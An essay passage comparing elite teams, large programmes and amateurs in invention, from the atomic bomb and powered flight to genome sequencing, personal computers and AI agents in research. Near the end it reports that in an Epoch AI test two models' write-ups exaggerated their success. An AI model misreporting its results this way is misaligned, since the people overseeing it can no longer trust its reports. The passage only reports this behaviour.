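The Soviet Union offers a different comparison because its scientists had an American design to work from. Spies at Los Alamos passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The destruction of Hiroshima had also shown that an atomic bomb would work.

A stolen bomb design spared Soviet scientists many wrong turns, but the country still had to mine uranium and build reactors and separation plants. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, roughly the same share of the population as in the United States. It should have needed far fewer if most of the effort had gone into the scientific ideas.

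The comparison is rough because the Soviet figure is second-hand, the workforce included many prisoners, and the country was recovering from a devastating war. Soviet physicists also had to check whether the stolen information was genuine and solve many problems themselves. But the comparison still supports Oppenheimer's point about industry, because reproducing the breakthrough required a large industrial effort even with good information about it.

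### How much was already known

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project succeeded under unusual conditions. Most of the hard science was finished before it began, and the task was narrow and well defined. Refugees from Europe had given the United States an exceptional concentration of experts. The government spent almost without limit because it feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. They conclude that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are still unknown.

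Their first point is broadly right but a little too strong. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's own history, nobody at Los Alamos in April 1943 had complete experimental proof that a bomb would work. They hadn't yet measured how many neutrons fast fission releases, and the time between one fission and the next might have been longer than they assumed. Too few neutrons or too long a delay could have ruled out an efficient explosion, though they thought this extremely unlikely. Scientists had known of plutonium for only two years. The problems with xenon and plutonium-240 were also surprises, or at least much worse than people had planned for.

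The scientists knew which facts they were missing and how to measure them. When Segrè's group tested a sample of plutonium and showed that the gun design would fail, Oppenheimer could move hundreds of people to another approach. In a field where researchers disagree about what counts as progress, a director has no such measurement to act on and might move everyone in the wrong direction.

The project's final goal was as easy to test as those of the open contests, even though the government selected its scientists and kept their work secret. The explosion in the desert showed that the bomb worked, so no panel of experts had to judge it.

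### A success that came just in time

The project is famous because it succeeded, but it barely did so before the war ended. By the summer of 1945 it had made three bombs, including the one tested in the desert. Wellerstein thinks the war could easily have ended without them if the project had taken a few months longer. Historians might then have described the same people and organisation as an enormous waste of wartime resources.

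The Manhattan Project is a weak guide to how often crash programmes succeed. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists calls for new Manhattan Projects on cancer, AIDS, solar power and even nutritional supplements, and people have since proposed one for AI safety. The people making these proposals chose one of the most successful large programmes in history as their model. A fair estimate of the success rate would have to include the programmes that spent heavily and produced little.

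The strong direction that lets an organisation move thousands of people quickly towards a goal may also make it hard to reconsider that goal. The Americans had started out of fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 the project's officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. They carried on and turned their attention to Japan. Scientists in Chicago wrote a report opposing the use of the bomb against a city, but Oppenheimer and other senior scientists advised against their proposal. The army also obstructed Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, when he tried to raise such questions.

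The Manhattan Project is evidence for combining a carefully chosen group of scientists with wide industrial capacity and strong direction. The United States had excellent physicists in 1940 but made slow progress until Bush and later Groves gave them priority and money. Germany also had excellent physicists throughout, but it never built the factories. The history can't show how much the scientists, the industrial capacity and the direction each contributed, because the American budget, workforce and leadership all changed within about a year.

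## Other small teams, large programmes and amateur movements

Other technologies allow a closer comparison than the American and German bomb projects because small teams, large programmes and amateurs worked on them at about the same time, often in the same country.

### Powered flight

In the 1890s Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, looked like the American most likely to build a flying machine. In May 1896 one of his unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile, and another flew about 5,000 feet later that year. According to Century Archives, the War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a pilot, and the Smithsonian added $20,000. By late 1900 he employed a chief engineer, Charles Manly, along with seven machinists and three carpenters, according to Financial History (2017).

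Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian in May 1899 to ask what he should read about flight. In the letter, which *Information, Please* reproduces, he called himself "an enthusiast, but not a crank". He expected flight to come from "the experiments and investigations of a large number of independent workers", and hoped only to help whoever finally succeeded. The Smithsonian sent him a reading list and four pamphlets, one of them by Langley. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), he told Chanute, an older engineer who had become the field's main correspondent, that flight chiefly needed "skill rather than machinery". He also said that he tried not to think about flying during the bicycle season, because it hurt his business.

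The gliders that Wilbur built with his brother Orville produced much less lift than they had calculated. The standard formula was

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the wing area in square feet and *V* is the airspeed in miles per hour. *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for air pressure. The Wrights had taken *C* from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who died in a glider crash in 1896, and used an eighteenth-century value of 0.005 for *k*. They later measured *k* at about 0.0033, which cut the predicted lift by a third. Langley had already published a similar figure.

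The Wright brothers needed other people's data to start with, but then they needed to check it. In late 1901 they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings, and found that Lilienthal's tables were roughly right for his wings but not for theirs.

Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. He blamed the launching gear, but an account in Smithsonian Magazine attributes the failure to a structure he had scaled up from his models. A machine four times as large in every dimension weighs about 64 times as much, but its wing area and the cross-section of its struts are only 16 times as large. Nine days after the second crash, the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina, the longest covering 852 feet. They had spent less than $1,000, not counting their time.

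Langley had only about a dozen people, so neither team was large, although people often tell this as a story about two amateurs who beat a large government programme. The teams differed more in method. Langley concentrated on power, and his engine produced about 52 horsepower, compared with about 12 for the Wrights' engine, which their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built. The Wrights concentrated on control and made over 700 glides in 1902 before they added an engine. Manly, who was also Langley's pilot, had never flown a glider. The Wrights probably won because they worked on the right part of the problem, and it is hard to credit that to their team's size or their amateur status.

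Many other people had been working on flight. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, describes how experimenters in many countries shared their results for decades through publications, clubs, letters and visits. Inventors treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents filed before 1900 much as they treated articles. Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, identified more than a thousand contributors, though many joined only after 1906, when public flights changed people's ideas of what was possible. About 40% of those whose occupation he could find were engineers. Before the Wrights succeeded, nobody knew whether balloons, flapping wings, helicopters or gliders would work best, and different people tried each of them.

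Chanute and another experimenter, George Spratt, exchanged ideas and data with the Wrights, according to the Library of Congress, and both men visited their camp. Edward Huffaker, a former employee of Langley's who had written one of the pamphlets the Smithsonian sent, visited too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, the historian Tom Crouch explains that the Wrights were encouraged that a scientist of Langley's reputation believed in human flight and had flown models.

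*Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012) describes the Americans as less open, arguing that Europeans shared their designs freely while Americans competed to be first, with Chanute passing on what the Europeans had learned. The Wrights did become secretive once they were close to success, and later sued their rivals over patents. Both accounts may be right about different years, since people have more reason to share when nobody expects to make money soon.

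Other enthusiasts gave the Wrights data, examples of failure and some confidence, but the two brothers took the decisive step themselves. Someone else would probably have taken it before long. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew his own aeroplane 220 metres, although it was much harder to control than the Wrights' machine.

### Rocketry

Rocketry also started largely as a hobby, but it soon needed far more money than hobbyists had. In 1927 German enthusiasts founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, or Society for Space Travel, which grew to nearly 1,000 members. Most of them only paid dues and read its journal. At most a few dozen built rockets, working from 1930 at a disused ammunition depot in Berlin, and their best rockets rose about a kilometre.

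The German army wanted a long-range weapon. It watched the society's experiments and in 1932 hired Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student who belonged to the society. A few other members followed him, and the society collapsed within about two years. The army also recruited experienced engineers from industry.

The German army's V-2 rocket reached a height of about 85 kilometres on its first successful flight in October 1942. By then several thousand people worked at the army's rocket centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The programme cost roughly half a billion dollars at the time. From 1943 prisoners of the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assembled the missiles in underground tunnels, and about 20,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the camp complex died.

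American enthusiasts had a similar influence on a smaller scale. A dozen people, several of them science fiction writers, founded the American Interplanetary Society in New York in 1930 and later renamed it the American Rocket Society. In 1938 James Wyld, a member, tested an engine that used its own fuel to keep its walls from melting. Three years later he and three other members founded the company Reaction Motors, whose engine powered the first aircraft to break the sound barrier, in 1947.

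In 1936, two self-taught rocket builders in California, Jack Parsons and Ed Forman, teamed up with Frank Malina, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology. Their first government grant, in 1939, was for $1,000. Their group grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the first American satellite. A rocket from von Braun's team, by then working for the US Army, put the satellite into orbit in 1958.

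Robert Goddard, a physics professor in Massachusetts, is the closest American equivalent to a funded elite. He launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and in the 1930s he received well over $100,000 from the Guggenheim family, enough to employ a few assistants. He solved many problems before anyone else, but none of his rockets reached an altitude of three kilometres. He also shared so little of his work that other American groups had to repeat much of it.

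The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, employed about 400,000 people at its peak, more than three times as many as the Manhattan Project. It cost about $25 billion, far more than any amateur society could have raised.

The societies mattered mainly because they helped recruiters find people. In 1930 no university offered a degree in rocketry, so spending every weekend building rockets was better evidence of a young person's ability than any qualification. This evidence helped recruiters choose more accurately, and it was available because many people were free to join. But only a handful of the German society's thousand members went on to do important work. The army was already interested in rockets and might have built the V-2 without any of them, though probably later.

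### The human genome

The sequencing of the human genome is often described as a race between a slow public project and a fast private company. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to spend $3 billion over fifteen years. About 2,800 researchers from twenty institutions in six countries eventually took part. Celera, the company led by the biologist Craig Venter, started in 1998 with a few hundred staff and expected to finish in three years for about $300 million.

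The public budget, unlike Celera's, also paid for maps of the chromosomes, better machines and the genomes of simpler organisms. The American institute that led the project estimates that the draft sequence itself cost about $300 million worldwide, roughly what Celera planned to spend.

Both sides used a chemical method that Frederick Sanger's laboratory in Cambridge had published in 1977. It reads only several hundred letters of DNA at a time, so researchers have to break the genome into fragments, read them and work out how they overlap. The public project first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it knew, then broke up each piece. In 1997 James Weber and Gene Myers proposed breaking up the whole genome at once and using a computer to reassemble it. The project's leaders rejected the idea as too risky for a genome with so many repeated passages. Celera adopted the idea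 and hired Myers, whose team first showed that the approach worked by using it on the fruit fly genome.

Celera read enough fragments to cover the human genome 5.1 times. The public project posted its data online within a day of producing it. Celera downloaded this data and cut it into artificial fragments that covered the genome another 2.9 times. Public data therefore made up about 36% of what Celera assembled.

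In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that Celera's result had depended on this material. They said the artificial fragments overlapped so regularly that they preserved the public project's assembly. Myers and his colleagues disagreed. In 2004 Celera's scientists published an assembly made from the company's own fragments, and 97% of it matched the order and direction of the finished public sequence. This suggests that the method worked, but it doesn't show that Celera could have produced an equally good genome by June 2000 without help.

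After Celera appeared, the public project sped up and moved its target for a draft forward to 2000, but it nearly failed to assemble its data in time. Jim Kent, a graduate student in Santa Cruz who had once written animation software, wrote an assembly program in about four weeks. He completed the first public assembly on 22 June 2000, three days before Celera finished its own.

The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June. The public project finished its more careful version in 2003, but some stretches of the genome remained unread until another consortium completed them in 2022.

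Almost everyone on both sides was a professional, so the case is better evidence about organisation than about what enthusiasts can do. A large consortium with an agreed plan turned down a method that a smaller rival was free to try, and the rival then used data that only the consortium had promised to give away. Kent's program shows that one able person can make a large difference in a project of thousands if the data are open and the task is clear.

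### Personal computers

In 1970 the photocopier company Xerox opened a research centre, PARC, in Palo Alto, California. Its managers recruited some of the best computer scientists in the country, often people they already knew from government-funded projects. The computer science laboratory had only a few dozen researchers. In 1973 a few of them built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a screen that could show pages as they would look in print. PARC also developed the Ethernet network and the laser printer. But an Alto cost more than $10,000 to build, and Xerox never sold it as an ordinary product.

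The Homebrew Computer Club first met on 5 March 1975, when 32 people came to a garage in Menlo Park to see the Altair, a $400 kit computer based on a new Intel microprocessor. Anyone could join, and hundreds later did. Members shared circuit diagrams and software, and started more than twenty companies. Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, designed the first Apple computer to impress the other members. He offered it to his employer, which turned it down. The Apple II followed in 1977 at $1,298 and sold in the millions.

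Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* (2003) compares these early years of personal computing with the American steel industry a century before. In both cases, an invention or a change in the law made new experiments possible, and technical people then openly discussed, and sometimes shared, what they were developing. For the club, the invention was the microprocessor, which a small group of professional engineers had developed at Intel.

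The researchers at PARC worked out what a personal computer should do if cost were no obstacle, while the club's hobbyists worked out how to make one that people could afford, though their early machines did very little. Apple combined the two. Its engineers visited PARC in 1979, after Apple agreed to let Xerox buy about $1 million of its stock, and several PARC researchers later joined the company. Xerox's own attempt, the Star of 1981, cost over $16,000. Apple's Macintosh of 1984 offered many of the same features for $2,495.

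PARC was a success even though Xerox didn't dominate the market. The laser printer repaid the company's investment many times over, and most computers now follow the Alto's general design. But Xerox's managers did not recognize the value of what their elite group had made, and Hewlett-Packard's managers made a similar mistake about Wozniak. The club's members were better placed to judge whether a cheap computer was worth having because they were also the first customers.

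### Skilled craftsmen in Britain

Paired cases are still only individual examples. Economic historians have also studied much larger groups of people to find out who drove the Industrial Revolution.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, distinguished three kinds of contributor. Major inventors made the breakthroughs. "Tweakers" improved and debugged them, and adapted them to new uses. "Implementers" built, installed and repaired the machines but didn't need to be creative. James Watt, for example, needed John Wilkinson to bore accurate cylinders for his steam engine and William Murdoch to improve it. In 1765 Watt complained that his main obstacle in building engines was always the smith's work.

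Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographies of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830, using dictionaries of engineers and histories of particular industries. Everyone on the list had made at least a small improvement, and most spent their careers on existing techniques. About two thirds of those whose education is known had been apprentices, and about a quarter had gone to university. Forty percent never took out a patent. Just over half had published something or belonged to a scientific or technical society, though in textiles only about 10% had.

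The study also compared 72 famous people, such as Watt and Richard Arkwright, with the full list. The famous people were more likely to own a business, and 21% of them had more than ten patents, compared with 5% overall. Otherwise the two groups had similar backgrounds, including a high rate of apprenticeship. This makes it harder to distinguish sharply between the geniuses and the craftsmen just below them.

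Meisenzahl and Mokyr concluded that a few thousand people, drawn from the most skilled 3–5% of workers, may have played a crucial role. They argued that these workers were Britain's particular strength. France also produced important inventions, including the Jacquard loom and a machine for making continuous rolls of paper, but several were first used in Britain, where workmen could build and maintain them.

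That is a plausible account, but the biographies can't test it. The study has no matching list of French or German craftsmen, so it can't show that Britain had more of them, or estimate how much slower growth would have been with fewer craftsmen. It also includes only people who left a record. The researchers acknowledged that most competent technicians are impossible to trace and that nearly all failed inventions have been forgotten.

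### Encyclopédie subscribers in France

*Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) compared places with more and fewer such people. It used the subscription list for an edition of the *Encyclopédie*, a French Enlightenment reference work that described crafts and machines in detail. The edition appeared between 1777 and 1780 and cost 384 livres, about half a year's wages for a carpenter. The list recorded 7,081 subscriptions in France, about one for every 4,000 people. The study used subscriptions per person in 193 cities as a measure of how many scientifically minded people lived in each.

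In the century after 1750, when French industry began to grow, cities with at least one subscriber typically grew by about 67%, compared with 30% for the rest. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, which could explain part of the gap. But when Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared cities of similar size, those with subscribers still ended up about 16% larger than they otherwise would have been. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) later estimated that going from no subscribers to a level that a quarter of cities exceeded made a city's population 21–47% larger by 1850, depending on the method.

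Before 1750 there was little or no such relationship. In a fixed set of cities, the estimated effect was nearly six times as large after 1750 as before. Literacy didn't predict growth in either period, and neither did a city's total purchases of books from a large publisher. The pattern also appeared in a survey of about 14,000 French firms from around 1840. Firms in industries with many recent inventions were more productive where there had been more subscribers, while firms in older industries were not.

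The *Encyclopédie* itself probably didn't cause the growth, and Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't claim that it did. They found that cities with a scientific society before 1750 also grew faster afterwards, so the knowledgeable people seem to have been there already. Wealth is a more serious alternative explanation, because only well-off people could afford the books, and they could also afford to build factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer replied that the number of noble families in an area didn't predict growth by itself. This weakens the objection, but nobility is a rough measure of wealth because many of the richest merchants had no title.

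Subscribers resembled both elites and enthusiasts. They were a tiny, educated minority, but nobody had selected them for ability, and they subscribed because they wanted to know how things worked. In Besançon, where the names survive, 39% were nobles, 28% public officials and 11% clergy.

The study supports having more such people in more places, but provides little evidence that raising everyone's basic education would have started industrial growth. This may apply only to the early period. In later work on France, Squicciarini notes that by the late nineteenth century more complicated machines required technical skills from a wider group of workers.

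### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The table compares the four technologies. The sizes are approximate and depend on what counts as the discovery and the completion.

| Technology | Nature of the task | How clear success was | Size at discovery | Size at completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Learning to control a flying machine | Very clear, since the machine flew or crashed | Two brothers and a mechanic | The same three people for the first aeroplane |
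| Rocketry | Making a known principle work on a much larger scale | Clear from height and range | Groups of a few people to a few dozen | Several thousand at Peenemünde, plus forced labourers; about 400,000 for Apollo |
| Human genome | Repeating a known method millions of times and assembling the results | Partly clear, because people disagreed about how many gaps to accept | One laboratory for the sequencing method | About 2,800 researchers in the public project and a few hundred staff at Celera |
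| Personal computers | Deciding what the machine should do and making it cheap | Unclear until people bought it | A few dozen researchers at PARC; one engineer for the first Apple | Companies with thousands of employees |

In the table, small groups seem to make the breakthroughs and large groups seem to complete the work. This pattern comes partly from the definitions. For aviation, the last column would contain thousands of people if "completion" meant a reliable airliner, and the first row would contain dozens of experimenters in several countries if "discovery" included everyone whose results the Wrights used.

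The date at which a history ends affects its conclusion just as much. In 1896 Langley was ahead of everyone, and a historian writing then would have praised the Smithsonian for backing an eminent scientist. In 1973 the most advanced personal computer belonged to a selected group at PARC. By 1978 the hobbyists seemed to have won, and by 1984 the best-known machine owed a great deal to both groups.

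Someone arguing for elites could also cite other technologies, such as the transistor and AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Three physicists at Bell Laboratories, John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, did most of the work behind the first transistors, and a selected team at Google DeepMind built AlphaFold. Someone arguing for amateurs could cite the discovery of comets. These examples are accurate, but they don't show how often either approach works.

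Survivorship bias makes this worse. It arises when people study only the cases that lasted or succeeded, because the others left little trace. Suppose 200 amateur teams, each with a 1% chance of success, and five well-funded teams, each with a 20% chance, attempt the same problem. On average, two amateur teams and one funded team will succeed. A book about the successes would make amateurs look twice as good, even though each funded team was twenty times as likely to succeed as each amateur team.

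Those invented figures don't prove that a funder should prefer the five teams. If each amateur team spent as little as the Wrights and each funded team as much as Langley, the amateurs would cost $100,000 per success and the funded teams $350,000. But the amateur figure excludes years of unpaid work, and a funder who picked one amateur team would almost certainly get nothing. To choose between the two groups, the funder needs to know how many teams failed, which histories of invention tend to omit.

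Failures by famous people are an exception, because newspapers reported them at the time. Langley's two crashes are well known, but few people can name an amateur who spent ten years on flapping wings. This makes funded projects look worse relative to amateur ones than they really were.

The official account of a case can also change. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, a rival of the Wrights, rebuilt Langley's machine and got it briefly into the air. The Smithsonian, the national museum, then described the government scientist's machine as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a person in flight. Orville Wright was so angry that he sent the original Wright aeroplane to a museum in London in 1928. The Smithsonian did not disclose Curtiss's extensive modifications until 1942, nearly thirty years after the flight, according to WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012). The Wrights' aeroplane returned to the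 United States in 1948.

A fairer test would start with a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew the results. The French study comes closest, because it includes cities that stagnated as well as those that grew. Nobody has a similar list of everyone who tried to fly before 1903 and what each spent. Patents and journals record some failures, but not those of experimenters who gave up without publishing anything.

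## Teams and AI agents in AI research

Histories of invention often leave out many contributors, but AI papers list their authors and sometimes what each one did. One AI company has also spent billions of dollars recruiting an elite group. Since 2025 the field has had a new kind of worker, the AI agent, which can be copied as often as someone will pay for the computing power.

### From three authors to three thousand

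The table compares five well-known AI systems, using the author lists and training details that their developers published.

| System | What it does | Named authors | Computing for the main training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Recognises objects in pictures | 3 | Two gaming graphics cards for about six days |
| Transformer (2017) | Processes text; now the basis of most language models | 8 | Eight chips for three and a half days |
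| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 34 | 128 processor cores for about eleven days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasons through problems step by step | About 200 | 2,048 chips for about two months, for the model it was built on |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | General-purpose assistant | More than 3,000 | Not disclosed |

The growth from three authors to 3,000 exaggerates how much teams have grown, because laboratories have different rules about whom to list. Gemini 2.5 is also a large product with many parts, while the Transformer paper describes a single design.

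"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, credits its eight authors equally and lists what each did. All eight were then working at or with Google. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed using attention, a mechanism that weighs each word against the others, instead of the usual method of reading text word by word. Noam Shazeer proposed much of the mechanism's form. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and the other four tested variants and wrote software. Three other researchers had introduced attention in 2014 for translation.

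Even at larger laboratories, a particular idea may come from only a few people. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, credited Huazuo Gao and Wangding Zeng with the key innovations in a memory-saving form of attention it introduced in 2024. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that the technique began with one young researcher's idea and that a team then took months to make it work.

### The crowd that came first

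In rocketry, the largest groups arrived after a small group had shown what was possible. In AI, large numbers of people also did essential work before that point.

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students in Toronto, built AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five guesses for each test picture omitted the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three had improved a type of neural network from the 1980s and trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures from ImageNet, a database that Fei-Fei Li's group had compiled with about 49,000 paid online workers. Li later recalled that colleagues had advised her against the project and that she had struggled to get grants for it.

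A selected team at Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out over decades and placed in a public archive. The team also had a clear target in an open contest that had tested predictions against unpublished structures since 1994. About a hundred groups entered in 2020, and DeepMind's team beat the others by a wide margin.

These cases give some support to the Ortega hypothesis, since a few people made the advances but relied on the modest work of thousands. However, the ImageNet workers only labelled pictures and were easy to replace. Their work is evidence for paying for shared data and tests rather than for recruiting thousands of people to attempt the problem itself.

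Unequal access to computing power makes it harder to judge how exceptional the small groups were. In 2017 many university laboratories could have afforded eight chips for a few days, so cost alone doesn't explain why Google's group trained the first Transformer. But the final training run for DeepSeek's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, and few people outside large companies can test an idea at that scale. If most recent advances come from those companies, the reason may be that their researchers are better or that others lack the chips.

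### Meta's expensive recruits

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many developers. In June the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August it had recruited more than fifty researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI, Google and Apple. News reports put several of the pay packages above $200 million over four years.

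In October 2025 Meta also cut about 600 jobs from the unit but spared TBD Lab, where many of the new recruits worked. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which is essentially the reasoning behind Brooks's law.

The first new model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta called it "small and fast by design" and meant to use it to test methods before building larger models. Meta acknowledged that the model still had gaps in coding and long tasks. In September the company launched a personal assistant, which it described in *Introducing Muse* (2026).

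Muse Wonder Full, released in October, was much stronger. It scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model ability, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Days later, Meta released a version of Muse Spark that anyone could download. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest downloadable American model by a wide margin, though still behind two Chinese ones.

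In about eighteen months, Meta went from an embarrassing release to a place among the leading laboratories. That is a success for the company, but it is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because rivals had already shown what such models could do and a high score on the index doesn't require a new idea as important as the Transformer.

It is also impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the recruits, because after Llama 4 disappointed, Meta changed its leaders, researchers and computing capacity at about the same time. The American government had likewise changed several things at once when it took the atomic bomb seriously. Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips by the time of Llama 4, so chips alone weren't enough, but it trained its new models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

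The salaries could make sense even if Meta didn't think each recruit was worth hundreds of ordinary researchers. If fifty people each earned $50 million a year, their pay would total $2.5 billion. Meta spent roughly $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, so the recruits would cover their pay if they made that spending about 3.5% more productive. Kremer makes a similar argument for putting the most capable people where their mistakes would waste the most.

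Some of the people Meta hired soon left. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch had refused an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta disputed. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he joined in October and was leaving by the following September, after the Muse assistant was released. Meta also hired a team from the AI security company Virtue AI in June 2026 and let it go four months later. Stocktwits' *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires* quotes a spokesperson blaming "clashing work styles". A group that works well together in one organisation may not do so in another.

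This kind of recruitment mostly moves people around within the field. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, described Metz as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival laboratories. Meta gains by hiring someone from OpenAI, but a funder who only wants the problem solved gains nothing unless that person does better work in the new job.

Liang said that DeepSeek, by contrast, hired mostly new graduates and people a few years into their careers, and that he cared more about ability than experience. The company was selective too, but it looked for talent in people who cost far less to hire than researchers with a record at a rival laboratory. It had fewer chips than Meta and still produced models that competed with the best American ones in early 2025. Its success shows that a strong group need not consist of researchers who are already famous, though one company's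 example can't show that this is generally the better way to select people.

### Workers that can be copied

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little human direction. Agents change the choice between many researchers and a few elite ones because a funder can test several models, pick the best and run thousands of copies of it. A funder who wants many able people has to find each one separately.

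But identical agents tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model solves 1% of hard problems at the first attempt. If each further attempt had an independent 1% chance, a hundred attempts would solve a given problem 63% of the time. If the model can always solve one problem in a hundred and never the other 99, a hundred attempts are no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Hong and Page's theorem compared a mixed group with copies of the single best problem solver. That comparison seemed artificial when Thompson criticised the theorem, but laboratories that run agents now face a choice close to it.

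Copies are especially useful when there are many separate problems to try. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. No group of mathematicians could have attempted nearly as many in a comparable time. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the mathematicians' blog Xena Project, which left people to check the other 400 or so.

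Agents can also divide up one enormous task. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993 and repaired a serious gap with Richard Taylor's help before publishing it in 1995. Dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude rewrote a simplified version of the argument in the language Lean. It took them 11 days and 13 million lines of code. The only mathematical guidance from a person came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told them what to work on next.

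The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where Peng and Chen work. The platform kept a map of which statements depended on which others, so each agent could choose a useful statement to prove next and reuse what the others had finished. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof. Anthropic didn't run a controlled comparison, but better organisation is a more likely reason for the change than the number or ability of the agents.

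The agents also relied on Mathlib, a library of basic mathematics in Lean. Like ImageNet, it was the product of a great deal of earlier shared work, in this case by a large volunteer community over several years. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* puts the number of researchers who work on computer-checked mathematics in the thousands.

Axiom Math organised its agents more loosely. In October 2026 it announced that dozens of them had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. It then did the same for the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. According to a staff member cited in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company imposed a partial hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks within it.

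In these projects Lean checked every step, so one person could direct dozens of agents without reading everything they wrote. A person supervising dozens of beginners has no such check on their work. The agents were also translating mathematics that people had already worked out. AI can also produce new mathematics, as in the AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic contrasts with its own project.

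### Good engineers with poor judgement

AI companies already use large numbers of agents in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents could finish 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing some kinds of software. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's computing power. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that researchers already see agents as a substitute for many colleagues.

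Inventing a new method has proved harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to improve a training process. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

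Epoch AI made the comparison demanding by choosing a human method that had worked. Most researchers given the same task would probably not have invented anything as good either. Comparing agents with a talent pool would require knowing how often people fail at the same problem with the same budget.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgement as well as their invention. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

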